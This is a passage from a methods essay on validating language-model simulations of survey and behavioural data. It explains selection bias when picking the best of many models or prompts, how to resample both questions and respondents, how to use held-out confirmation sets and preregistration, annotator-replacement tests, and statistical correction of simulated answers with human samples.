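The correlation must also be measured on the score that determines the ranking. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 academic questions and 1,319 math problems. Across individual questions, the variants' results correlated at 0.90. But the variants were ranked by the unweighted average of their two accuracies, which correlated at only 0.46. The math results correlated at only 0.40, and math accuracy contributes 91% of the noise in the average because the math test has far fewer questions.

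The correlation of 0.46 applies to new samples of questions from the same academic subjects. When Yang and Chen redrew whole subjects instead, it rose to 0.92, because all five variants were strong and weak in the same subjects.

The same choice of measure arises in simulation studies. A researcher who ranks models by squared error needs the correlation between the models' squared errors rather than their raw errors. If two models' errors are normally distributed around zero and correlate at 0.65, their squared errors correlate at only 0.42.

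Yang and Chen also checked 394 cases on an older public leaderboard where one developer's model was claimed to be better than the next developer's below it. Only three of these leads were statistically significant, even without correcting for hidden attempts. The first-place model led by 2.6 standard errors. After allowing for uncertainty in their other estimates, they conclude that this lead would remain significant with seven hidden attempts if the variants correlated at 0.42 or more, and with 11 if they correlated at about 0.71 or more. A simulation study could report the same kind of result for its best prompt, as long as the researchers wrote all the prompts before seeing any scores.

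### New questions and new people

On a capability benchmark, the correct answers are usually fixed, and the noise comes mainly from the choice of tasks. A benchmark of human judgment also has sampling error in the human answers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) measures this error in a survey of social norms. Splitting each society's respondents into halves showed that about a fifth of the variation in average answers between societies was sampling noise. A model that predicted every society's true average exactly would still have correlated with the survey at only about 0.90.

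Some of this noise affects all models alike. If a sample contains unusually many liberals, every model that predicts too few liberal answers will look worse than it is. But the sample can also change the ranking, because a model that happens to err in the same direction as the sample will get too high a score.

Suppose a population is half liberal and half conservative. On each of 50 questions, 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives say yes, so the true share is 60%. Model A always predicts 58% and model B always predicts 62%, so they are equally good. A survey of 100 people happens to include 55 liberals and 45 conservatives. The expected share of yes answers in this group is 62%, which matches B's prediction. If people's answers to different questions are otherwise independent, B's average distance from the survey results will be about 1.3 percentage points lower than A's.

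Resampling the 50 questions gives this difference a standard error of about 0.005, so B's lead looks clearly significant. Yet a survey with 45 liberals would have given A the same lead, and more than a third of random samples are at least this unbalanced. Resampling questions can't detect this variation, because the same 55 liberals answered all of them. Adding questions makes the problem worse, since with 500 questions the standard error would be about 0.0015 and the false lead would look almost certain.

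Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives the general rule for benchmarks on which language models act as judges. With people in place of the judges, and leaving out repeated runs, the noise in a comparison of models is

variance = V(model × question) ÷ questions + V(model × person) ÷ people + V(rest) ÷ (questions × people)

V(model × question) measures how much the models' relative scores change from question to question, and V(model × person) measures how much they change from person to person. Effects that are the same for every model cancel out. The middle term doesn't contain the number of questions, so asking more questions can't reduce it.

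Anand estimated these terms from 350,000 judgments on four sets of questions. With one judge and 30 questions, the smallest detectable difference between two systems was 0.58 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, depending on the set. With infinitely many questions, it would still be 0.40 to 1.09. This limit is less severe for human benchmarks because they average over many people instead of one judge, but a survey of 100 people with hundreds of questions can easily reach the point where only more people would help.

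Resampling only the questions understates the uncertainty by an amount that depends on the design of the human study. If different people answer each question, their quirks vary from question to question, so resampling the questions captures most of the noise. The understatement is serious when the same people answer every question, as in most surveys and personality questionnaires.

The remedy is to resample both questions and people. In the procedure described in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the researcher draws questions and people at random, with replacement, and builds a new dataset from the drawn people's answers to the drawn questions. The researcher then scores every model on that dataset and repeats the process thousands of times. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) uses 10,000 such draws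 and applies each one to all the models, so that the chance variation they share cancels out when they are compared. For one analysis across models, it also resamples whole model families, because related models don't count as separate evidence.

A researcher could add redrawn people to Xu and colleagues' adjustment in the same way, although their proofs cover only redrawn tasks.

Resampling people makes models appear to match the population less well, because the new dataset contains some people several times and others not at all, and so is a noisier picture of the population. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found that this lowered scores by different amounts for different models. They therefore use the resamples only to calculate standard errors and take the scores from the original data.

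Their study extends the earlier comparison with Lithuanian employees from 37 to 47 text-generating models. The best models scored higher than a second sample of 100 real people, but the researchers conclude that a benchmark of this size can't rank the best models against people. They also point out that the top score is biased upward because it is the highest of 47 noisy estimates.

Selection may also affect another of their results. The newest release scored significantly lower than an earlier one in five of ten product lines, and significantly higher in none. When a line has several earlier releases, the best score among them is probably partly luck, so the newest release could score lower without being a worse model.

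### Tuning against the same benchmark

The number of attempts is not a meaningful guide to how inflated the best score is when each attempt depends on the last. A researcher might test a prompt, see that the model exaggerates party differences, add a warning about stereotypes and test again on the same human data. Software can automate this for thousands of prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue for evaluating the whole search procedure in such cases. They want to measure the average performance on new questions of whatever prompt the search returns for a given budget.

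The proposed method, SIREN, starts after the search ends. The researcher freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes questions that the search never used. A random part of these questions sets each prompt's weight, and the rest provides the scores. The final estimate averages the weighted scores over ten such splits. Its confidence interval covers only this final stage because the method never repeats the search.

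Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on math and law questions with 11 open models, two search programs and four budgets. They compared it with the common practice of scoring every shortlisted prompt on all the questions and reporting the best score. On average, the common practice gave scores 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search program. It could also reverse the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. For math with random search, the common practice agreed with the reference in 21 of 44 cases, while SIREN agreed in 42.

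Much of that gap isn't luck, however. The reference value is close to the average of the shortlist because it uses SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal for all the prompts. A prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 10% more weight than one with 30%. The best prompt may really be better than that average.

Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of luck better. They picked the best prompt on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged the scores over repeated splits. The common practice gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. This gap slightly overstates the inflation, because the best prompt is harder to identify from only half the questions. But it covers only the final choice from the shortlist. Scores on the questions used during the search would probably be inflated more.

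Researchers also reuse human benchmarks from earlier papers, so the search can continue across papers without any single researcher running it. For example, Kruse reused Engel and McAdams's answer scale for the vehicle survey. Resampling the 25 objects would not reveal the effect of this reuse, because every resample would use the same scale.

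## How to design a validation that finds reliably good models

To find out whether a winning model is good or merely lucky, a researcher has to test it again on human data that wasn't used to choose it. The data used to choose the model is the selection set, and the separate data used to test the chosen model is the confirmation set. Most of the work of keeping the two sets separate is in decisions the researcher has to make before anyone sees a score.

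### State the use and one main measure

Writing down the intended use of the model before validating it settles which measure to use and how large an error is tolerable. A city council might want to know what share of residents would support each of several new policies, to within 5 percentage points. Total variation distance directly measures the error in those shares. A charity choosing among ten fundraising appeals only needs to rank them correctly, so a correlation is a better measure.

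Researchers should decide which single measure they will use to choose the best model before they see any scores. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, configurations that did well on one measure often did poorly on another, so a researcher who picks the measure after seeing the scores can usually find one on which some model looks good. Results on the other measures are still worth publishing.

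If a simulation is meant to replace an experiment, the main measure should be whether it reaches the same conclusion as the experiment. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two algorithms that learn how a user likes texts to be written. When GPT-4o simulated the users, both algorithms beat a version without personalization after one round. With 30 human users, only one of the two improved over the session. This disagreement may be partly chance, because the human groups had only 8 to 13 members each, but a score for how human GPT-4o's edits looked would not have shown it.

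How strict the validation has to be also depends on how the model will be used. In what Hullman and colleagues call simulate-then-validate, researchers use a model to screen many possible study designs and then run the most promising ones on people. A mistake in screening wastes a study, but the human data will usually expose it. Screening still requires a model to be right about small effects, which are the hardest to get right. Hullman and colleagues cite a project in which simulations got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

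### Fix the candidates in advance

The list of candidates should give each one's full configuration, including a dated model version, because a provider can change the model behind a name. The checklist in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* also includes any definitions or norms supplied with the questions, the number of calls, and whether the researcher rescales the output. The configuration should also include a rule for handling refusals and unusable answers. This rule is easy to forget, but it can determine the ranking if one model refuses often. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) committed in advance to dropping invalid answers without replacing them.

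A fixed list of candidates shows readers how many were tried and prevents researchers from adding another after the confirmation data arrive. Researchers who want to tune prompts can list the tuning procedure as a candidate, along with its budget and the questions it may use, as long as they finalize the resulting prompt before the confirmation test.

The usual way to commit is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommended preregistering simulated predictions and wrote that they had not yet seen anyone do it. Manning and Horton have since done so, generating the model's answers and registering their analysis before any people took part. They later added one comparison that readers suggested, and anyone can check the public plan to confirm that it wasn't originally included.

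### Hold back questions as well as people

Splitting the respondents randomly into two halves helps catch a prompt that fits the first half only because of who happened to be in it, since that prompt will do worse on the second half. But both halves answered the same questions, so the split can't show whether the prompt works on other questions.

Manning and Horton illustrate the problem with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with a passive partner. Suppose people who have $20 offer between $6 and $9. With a prompt to choose random numbers between 6 and 9, the model will predict the offers of any half of those people well but fail completely when the sum is $5. A prompt such as "You are self-interested but fair" could fit the same data and also work for other sums.

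Manning and Horton found the same thing in real data from the 11–20 game. Each of two players asks for 11 to 20 shekels and receives that amount, and a player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts that each told GPT-4o always to pick a particular number, then weighted them to fit the choices of fewer than 200 people. The fit was perfect, with a KL divergence of 0. A mixture of prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning fit less well, with a divergence of 0.30.

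On two variants of the game with different rules, the strategic prompts scored 0.15 and 0.28, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for GPT-4o without instructions. The fixed-number prompts did worse than no instructions. A researcher who had tested the prompts only on held-out people would have chosen the wrong ones.

When the data come from several studies, each study should go entirely into one set or the other, because questions from the same study share a topic, a style of wording and a group of participants. For simulations of individuals, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) proposes a similar split within a survey. The model receives a person's answers to some questions and predicts that person's answers to others, which cover related but different attitudes.

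The strictest split holds back both people and questions. If 400 people answered 200 questions, the researcher chooses a model using 200 people's answers to 100 questions and tests it on the other 200 people's answers to the other 100, which leaves half of the answers unused. Recruiting new people to answer the test questions avoids this waste.

### Guard against memorized studies

A model can match human judgments because it memorized them. To rule this out, Hullman and colleagues say that researchers who want to generalize from a few tested scenarios to a population of scenarios need a model that wasn't trained on any scenario in that population. They note that few validations check for overlap with the training data. Of the 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, three tested models on new data. Only one, the GPT-4 study of 70 survey experiments, also compared the model with human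 forecasts of the same results.

The human forecasts matter because some results are easy to guess. After adjusting for measurement error, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.84 for laypeople and 0.82 for GPT-3.5. Anthis and colleagues point out that the study didn't report how well GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

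The safest approach is to record the model's predictions before collecting the human data. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) comes close to following the whole protocol described so far. Its pilot compared seven models on 32 held-out questions from the 2024 wave of a survey. The main study then had GPT-4.1 and two versions of it fine-tuned on earlier respondents answer new questions from 2026 in place of 1,271 people. The GPT-4.1 release it used dates from April 2025, so the model's training text can't contain the 2026 answers.

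Using recent data doesn't guarantee that the questions are new. Many surveys repeat their questions for decades, and a model trained on the 2016 results will do well on the 2026 ones if opinion has barely changed. That is fine for someone who wants to predict the next wave of a survey, but it doesn't show that the model can predict answers to a question nobody has asked before.

When new data are too expensive, a researcher can use a model whose training text is public and search that text for the study. The researcher can also compare scores on published studies with scores on similar unpublished ones. As the dispute over moral judgments showed, it also helps to make small wording changes that alter a scenario's meaning, provided that people find the new versions clear.

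### Sample scenarios from a defined population

Manning and Horton avoided the training requirement. They first defined every scenario their conclusion would apply to, by varying six features of the 11–20 game, such as the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. The combinations make about 883,000 games, nearly all of them new. They drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each, about three people per game.

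Because the draw was random, the average score on the sampled games is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole population. This holds even if the model has memorized a few of the games, since the sample contains memorized games in about the same proportion as the population. The guarantee applies only to this population of games and this sampling method.

Three people per game sounds like far too few, but the mathematics favors it. For an average score over games,

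(standard error)² = (variation between games + noise of one answer ÷ people per game) ÷ number of games

Adding people to each game reduces only the second term in the brackets, while adding games reduces the whole expression. Suppose the noise variance of one answer is four times the variance between games. With 4,500 people in total, 1,500 games with three people each then give less than half the standard error of 150 games with 30 people each.

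This works because Manning and Horton score the log of the probability the model gave to each person's actual choice, which is a fair score even for a single person. Total variation distance needs more people per game, because the shares of people choosing each option are very noisy when calculated from only three people.

The same design would suit many surveys. A market researcher could list every combination of price, brand and feature a product might have, draw 100 of them, and collect human answers only for those.

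### From 30 models to three finalists

Suppose a researcher has 30 models and human answers to 200 questions, and randomly assigns 100 questions to selection and 100 to confirmation. Each model's score is its average distance from the human shares. Suppose also that each model's distance has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, and that the distances of any two models correlate at 0.5. The difference between two models' distances on the same question then also has a standard deviation of 0.15, so their average difference over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.15 ÷ √100 = 0.015.

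If all 30 models were equally good, the winner would look about 0.02 closer to people's judgments on the selection set than it really is. The selection score is therefore useful for choosing a model, but not for reporting how closely that model matches people.

Selecting several finalists is better than selecting one because the best model often doesn't rank first. If one model is truly 0.02 closer to people than 29 others that are all equally close, it will rank first on the selection set only about 45% of the time, but in the top three about 70% of the time. A longer shortlist would include it more often but would require a stricter correction for multiple testing later.

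On the confirmation set, the researcher tests each of the three finalists once against a baseline, using Holm's correction for three tests. A single uncorrected comparison has 80% power to detect a difference of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the power), or about 0.04. Holm's first step uses a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 3, which raises the detectable difference to about 0.05. Detecting smaller differences requires many more questions.

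| Difference to detect | Questions for one uncorrected test | Questions at Holm's first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 110 | 150 |
| 0.03 | 200 | 260 |
| 0.02 | 440 | 590 |
| 0.01 | 1,770 | 2,360 |

These figures allow only for luck with the questions, not for luck with the people who answered them.

With fewer than 590 questions, a researcher can't reliably distinguish finalists that differ by 0.02, and should treat them as tied and choose the cheapest. Picking the finalist that scores best on the confirmation set brings back a small winner's curse, because the winning score will be too high by about 0.009 on average if the three finalists are equally good. Naming the main candidate before the test avoids this bias.

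The confirmation set works only once. If all three finalists fail and the researcher tests the next three on the same set, the failures have influenced the choice of models, so the confirmation set has become a second selection set.

### What the finalists have to beat

A model's distance of 0.10 from the human answers means little without a floor and a ceiling for performance. The floor is the distance of a uniform guess, and the ceiling is the human split-half reference, the distance between two random halves of the human sample. If 200 people answered each question, with a typical split of 70/30, random halves of 100 people will differ by about 0.05, while a uniform guess will miss by 0.20. A model that scores 0.10 against one of those halves has covered two thirds of the distance between guessing and a second sample of people.

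The baseline should be the best prediction available without a language model. This might be the average split on similar past questions when predicting a new question, or the national figure applied to every group when predicting demographic groups. Where real answers to the same questions exist, the baseline should use them, since a lookup table built from such answers matched or beat every language model in one comparison earlier in 2026. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* treats ordinary statistical models trained on the same population as a strong baseline. The baseline may use only information that the researcher would have when making a real prediction.

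Even a crude baseline, such as a uniform guess, can be hard to beat. In the 1,490 games that remained after exclusions, Manning and Horton's strategic prompts gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions, 1.48 times as much as a well-known theory of how deeply people reason about each other, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium. But they gave those choices only 1.22 times as much probability as a uniform guess, so the uniform guess did better than both theories and GPT-4o without instructions. Without the uniform guess as a baseline, the improvement from the prompts would have looked much larger.

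### Publish every attempt and test again

The published results should include the scores of all 30 models on the selection set and the prompts that failed. Readers can then calculate rank intervals, and the next researcher doesn't have to repeat the search. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which tested annotation models, shows how much an unreported choice of prompt can add to the number of passes. With one standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95. Some of the 24 extra passes came from better prompts and some from having more chances to pass, and only new data could separate the two.

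A validation has to be repeated for each new kind of task. In the same results, every language model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on judgments of persuasiveness. Omar and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt.

An updated model also needs a new test. Rerunning the old confirmation questions is a quick first check, and a sharp drop in performance is a good reason to stop using the new version. But a researcher who reruns those questions after every update and keeps the version that does best is using them to select a model. Holding back a fresh batch of questions for each major update prevents this.

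### Testing whether a model can replace one more person

Some researchers who have people rate or label items, such as reviews by their tone, want to know whether a model could replace the next person they would hire. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people to label the same set of items, usually 50 to 100.

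1. Set one person aside. For each item, measure how well that person's label agrees with the labels of the others, and how well the model's label agrees with them.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share exceeds the person's share minus a margin ε. The margin allows for the model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
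4. Repeat this for every person and apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to the p-values.
5. Count the people the model beat. If they make up at least half of the group, the model passes.

Suppose there are 100 items, and the model does at least as well as the excluded person on 70 of them, while the person does at least as well as the model on 72. With ε at 0.2, the p-value is about 0.01. If the comparison gives this result for two of three people, both wins remain significant after the correction and the model passes. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is about 0.15 and the model fails on the same data.

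The plan therefore has to include the margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The correction covers only the people in one test, so a researcher who tests three finalists against three people should correct for all nine p-values together, much as Calderon and colleagues recommend when one model is tested in several domains.

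This test has a serious limitation when the goal is to simulate human judgment. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories, the ideal annotator always gives the majority's label. If people split 70/30 on every item, a model that never gave the minority answer would score perfectly, although its total variation distance from the human distribution would be 0.3. Something similar happened with ratings of how consistent summaries were with the original text. People gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a weak model, also gave it very often and passed, while stronger models gave it only about 30% of the time and failed.

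The test that Omar and colleagues published in November 2026 removes the need for the same people to label every item. It requires at least three human labels per item, which can come from anyone.

1. Draw items at random with replacement, and draw three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate the agreement within each panel. Omar and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.
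4. Subtract the human panel's agreement from the mixed panel's, and add a margin of 10% of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04.
5. Repeat this a few hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the draws.

This is a non-inferiority test, a one-sided version of the equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that the model lowers agreement by more than the margin. In simulations with 100 items, an annotator more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time, while a less accurate one passed under 5% of the time. On a set of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

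Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. They also warn that the test can't detect errors the model shares with people. Such errors are a problem for labeling, but a simulation of human judgment should reproduce them.

Omar and colleagues' warning about minority views matters more here. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all annotators were pooled. Only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Omar and colleagues offer a variant that tests each group separately, and another that also rejects a model for making the panel agree too much. But the test uses only one answer per item from the model, so it can't show whether the model can predict how people's answers divide. A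 researcher who wants to estimate the share of people who give each answer should score the model's predictions of those shares.

### Correct the simulated answers with human ones

A model can pass every test above and still distort a later analysis. Suppose it overestimates donations by Democrats by $5 and underestimates donations by Republicans by $5. In an evenly divided sample, its average is right, but the gap between the parties is wrong by $10. Hullman and colleagues cite simulations in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, yet a regression on its labels gave estimates that were off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 40% of the time.

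Statistical correction doesn't need a perfect model. The researcher has the model answer many cases, collects human answers for a random sample of them, and uses that sample to measure the model's error and correct for it.

corrected estimate = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the paired cases

Suppose average support for a policy is 0.62 across 10,000 simulated answers. In 200 cases with both a human and a simulated answer, the human average is 0.07 lower than the simulated average. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.07 = 0.55. If the 200 cases are a random sample from the same population and did not influence the model, this estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the model is.

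A bad model, however, makes the estimate less precise. An estimate from the 200 human answers alone would have a standard error of about 0.035. If the model gives the same yes-or-no answer as the person in 85% of cases, the correction reduces the standard error to 0.027, as if the researcher had surveyed about 330 people. If it matches only 70% of the time, the standard error is 0.039, which is worse than using the human answers alone.

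Prediction-powered inference, the best-known method of this kind, avoids such losses by adjusting how much weight the model gets.

corrected estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average over all cases − simulated average in the paired cases)

A λ of 1 gives the full correction, and a λ of 0 gives the human average alone. The method estimates the λ that minimizes the standard error, so in large samples the result is at least as precise as one from the human data alone.

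Adding simulated answers to human data has brought only small gains so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another project reached 14% on two large surveys. More simulated answers wouldn't help much, because the limit depends on how well the model predicts individual people. If human and simulated answers correlate at r, then n human answers combined with unlimited simulated answers are worth at most n ÷ (1 − r²) human answers. A correlation of 0.35 would produce a gain of roughly 13%, and doubling the value of the human data would require a correlation of 0.71.

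The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher also uses the 200 cases to choose the model. Suppose 30 models all estimate support at 0.62 when it is really 0.55, and the researcher keeps the one that comes closest to the people in those cases. That model will have happened to give unusually few yes answers there. If the models' answers correlate at about 0.5, its measured error will be about 0.02 or 0.03 instead of 0.07, and the corrected estimate will be close to 0.60. The confidence interval won't account for this error, because it is calculated as if the 200 cases had played no part in the choice.

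The researcher can choose the model using other data, or split the 200 cases in half. With a split, the researcher picks the model that does best on the first hundred cases, corrects its estimate using the second hundred, repeats the process with the halves swapped, and averages the two estimates. This uses every human answer without correcting a model on the same answers used to choose it.

### When the human data are enough

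Hullman and colleagues object that a researcher with enough human answers to measure a model's error may have enough to answer the original question without the model. In the example above, 200 people alone give a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The correction with a very accurate model reduces it to 5, about the same as adding 130 respondents. For an ordinary online survey, paying 130 more people is simpler than building and defending a simulation. The correction makes more sense when each participant is expensive or hard to find, as in many health studies.

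The protocol faces the same objection, since it requires human answers to 200 questions before the model is of any use. This can be worthwhile if the model then answers many more questions, but the validation supports definite conclusions about those only if they come from the same population as the tested ones. A company with 2,000 questions to answer could collect human data on a random 200, use half of them to choose a model and use the other half to test it. It would then know roughly how far off the model is on average for the remaining 1,800, but not which of those answers are badly wrong.
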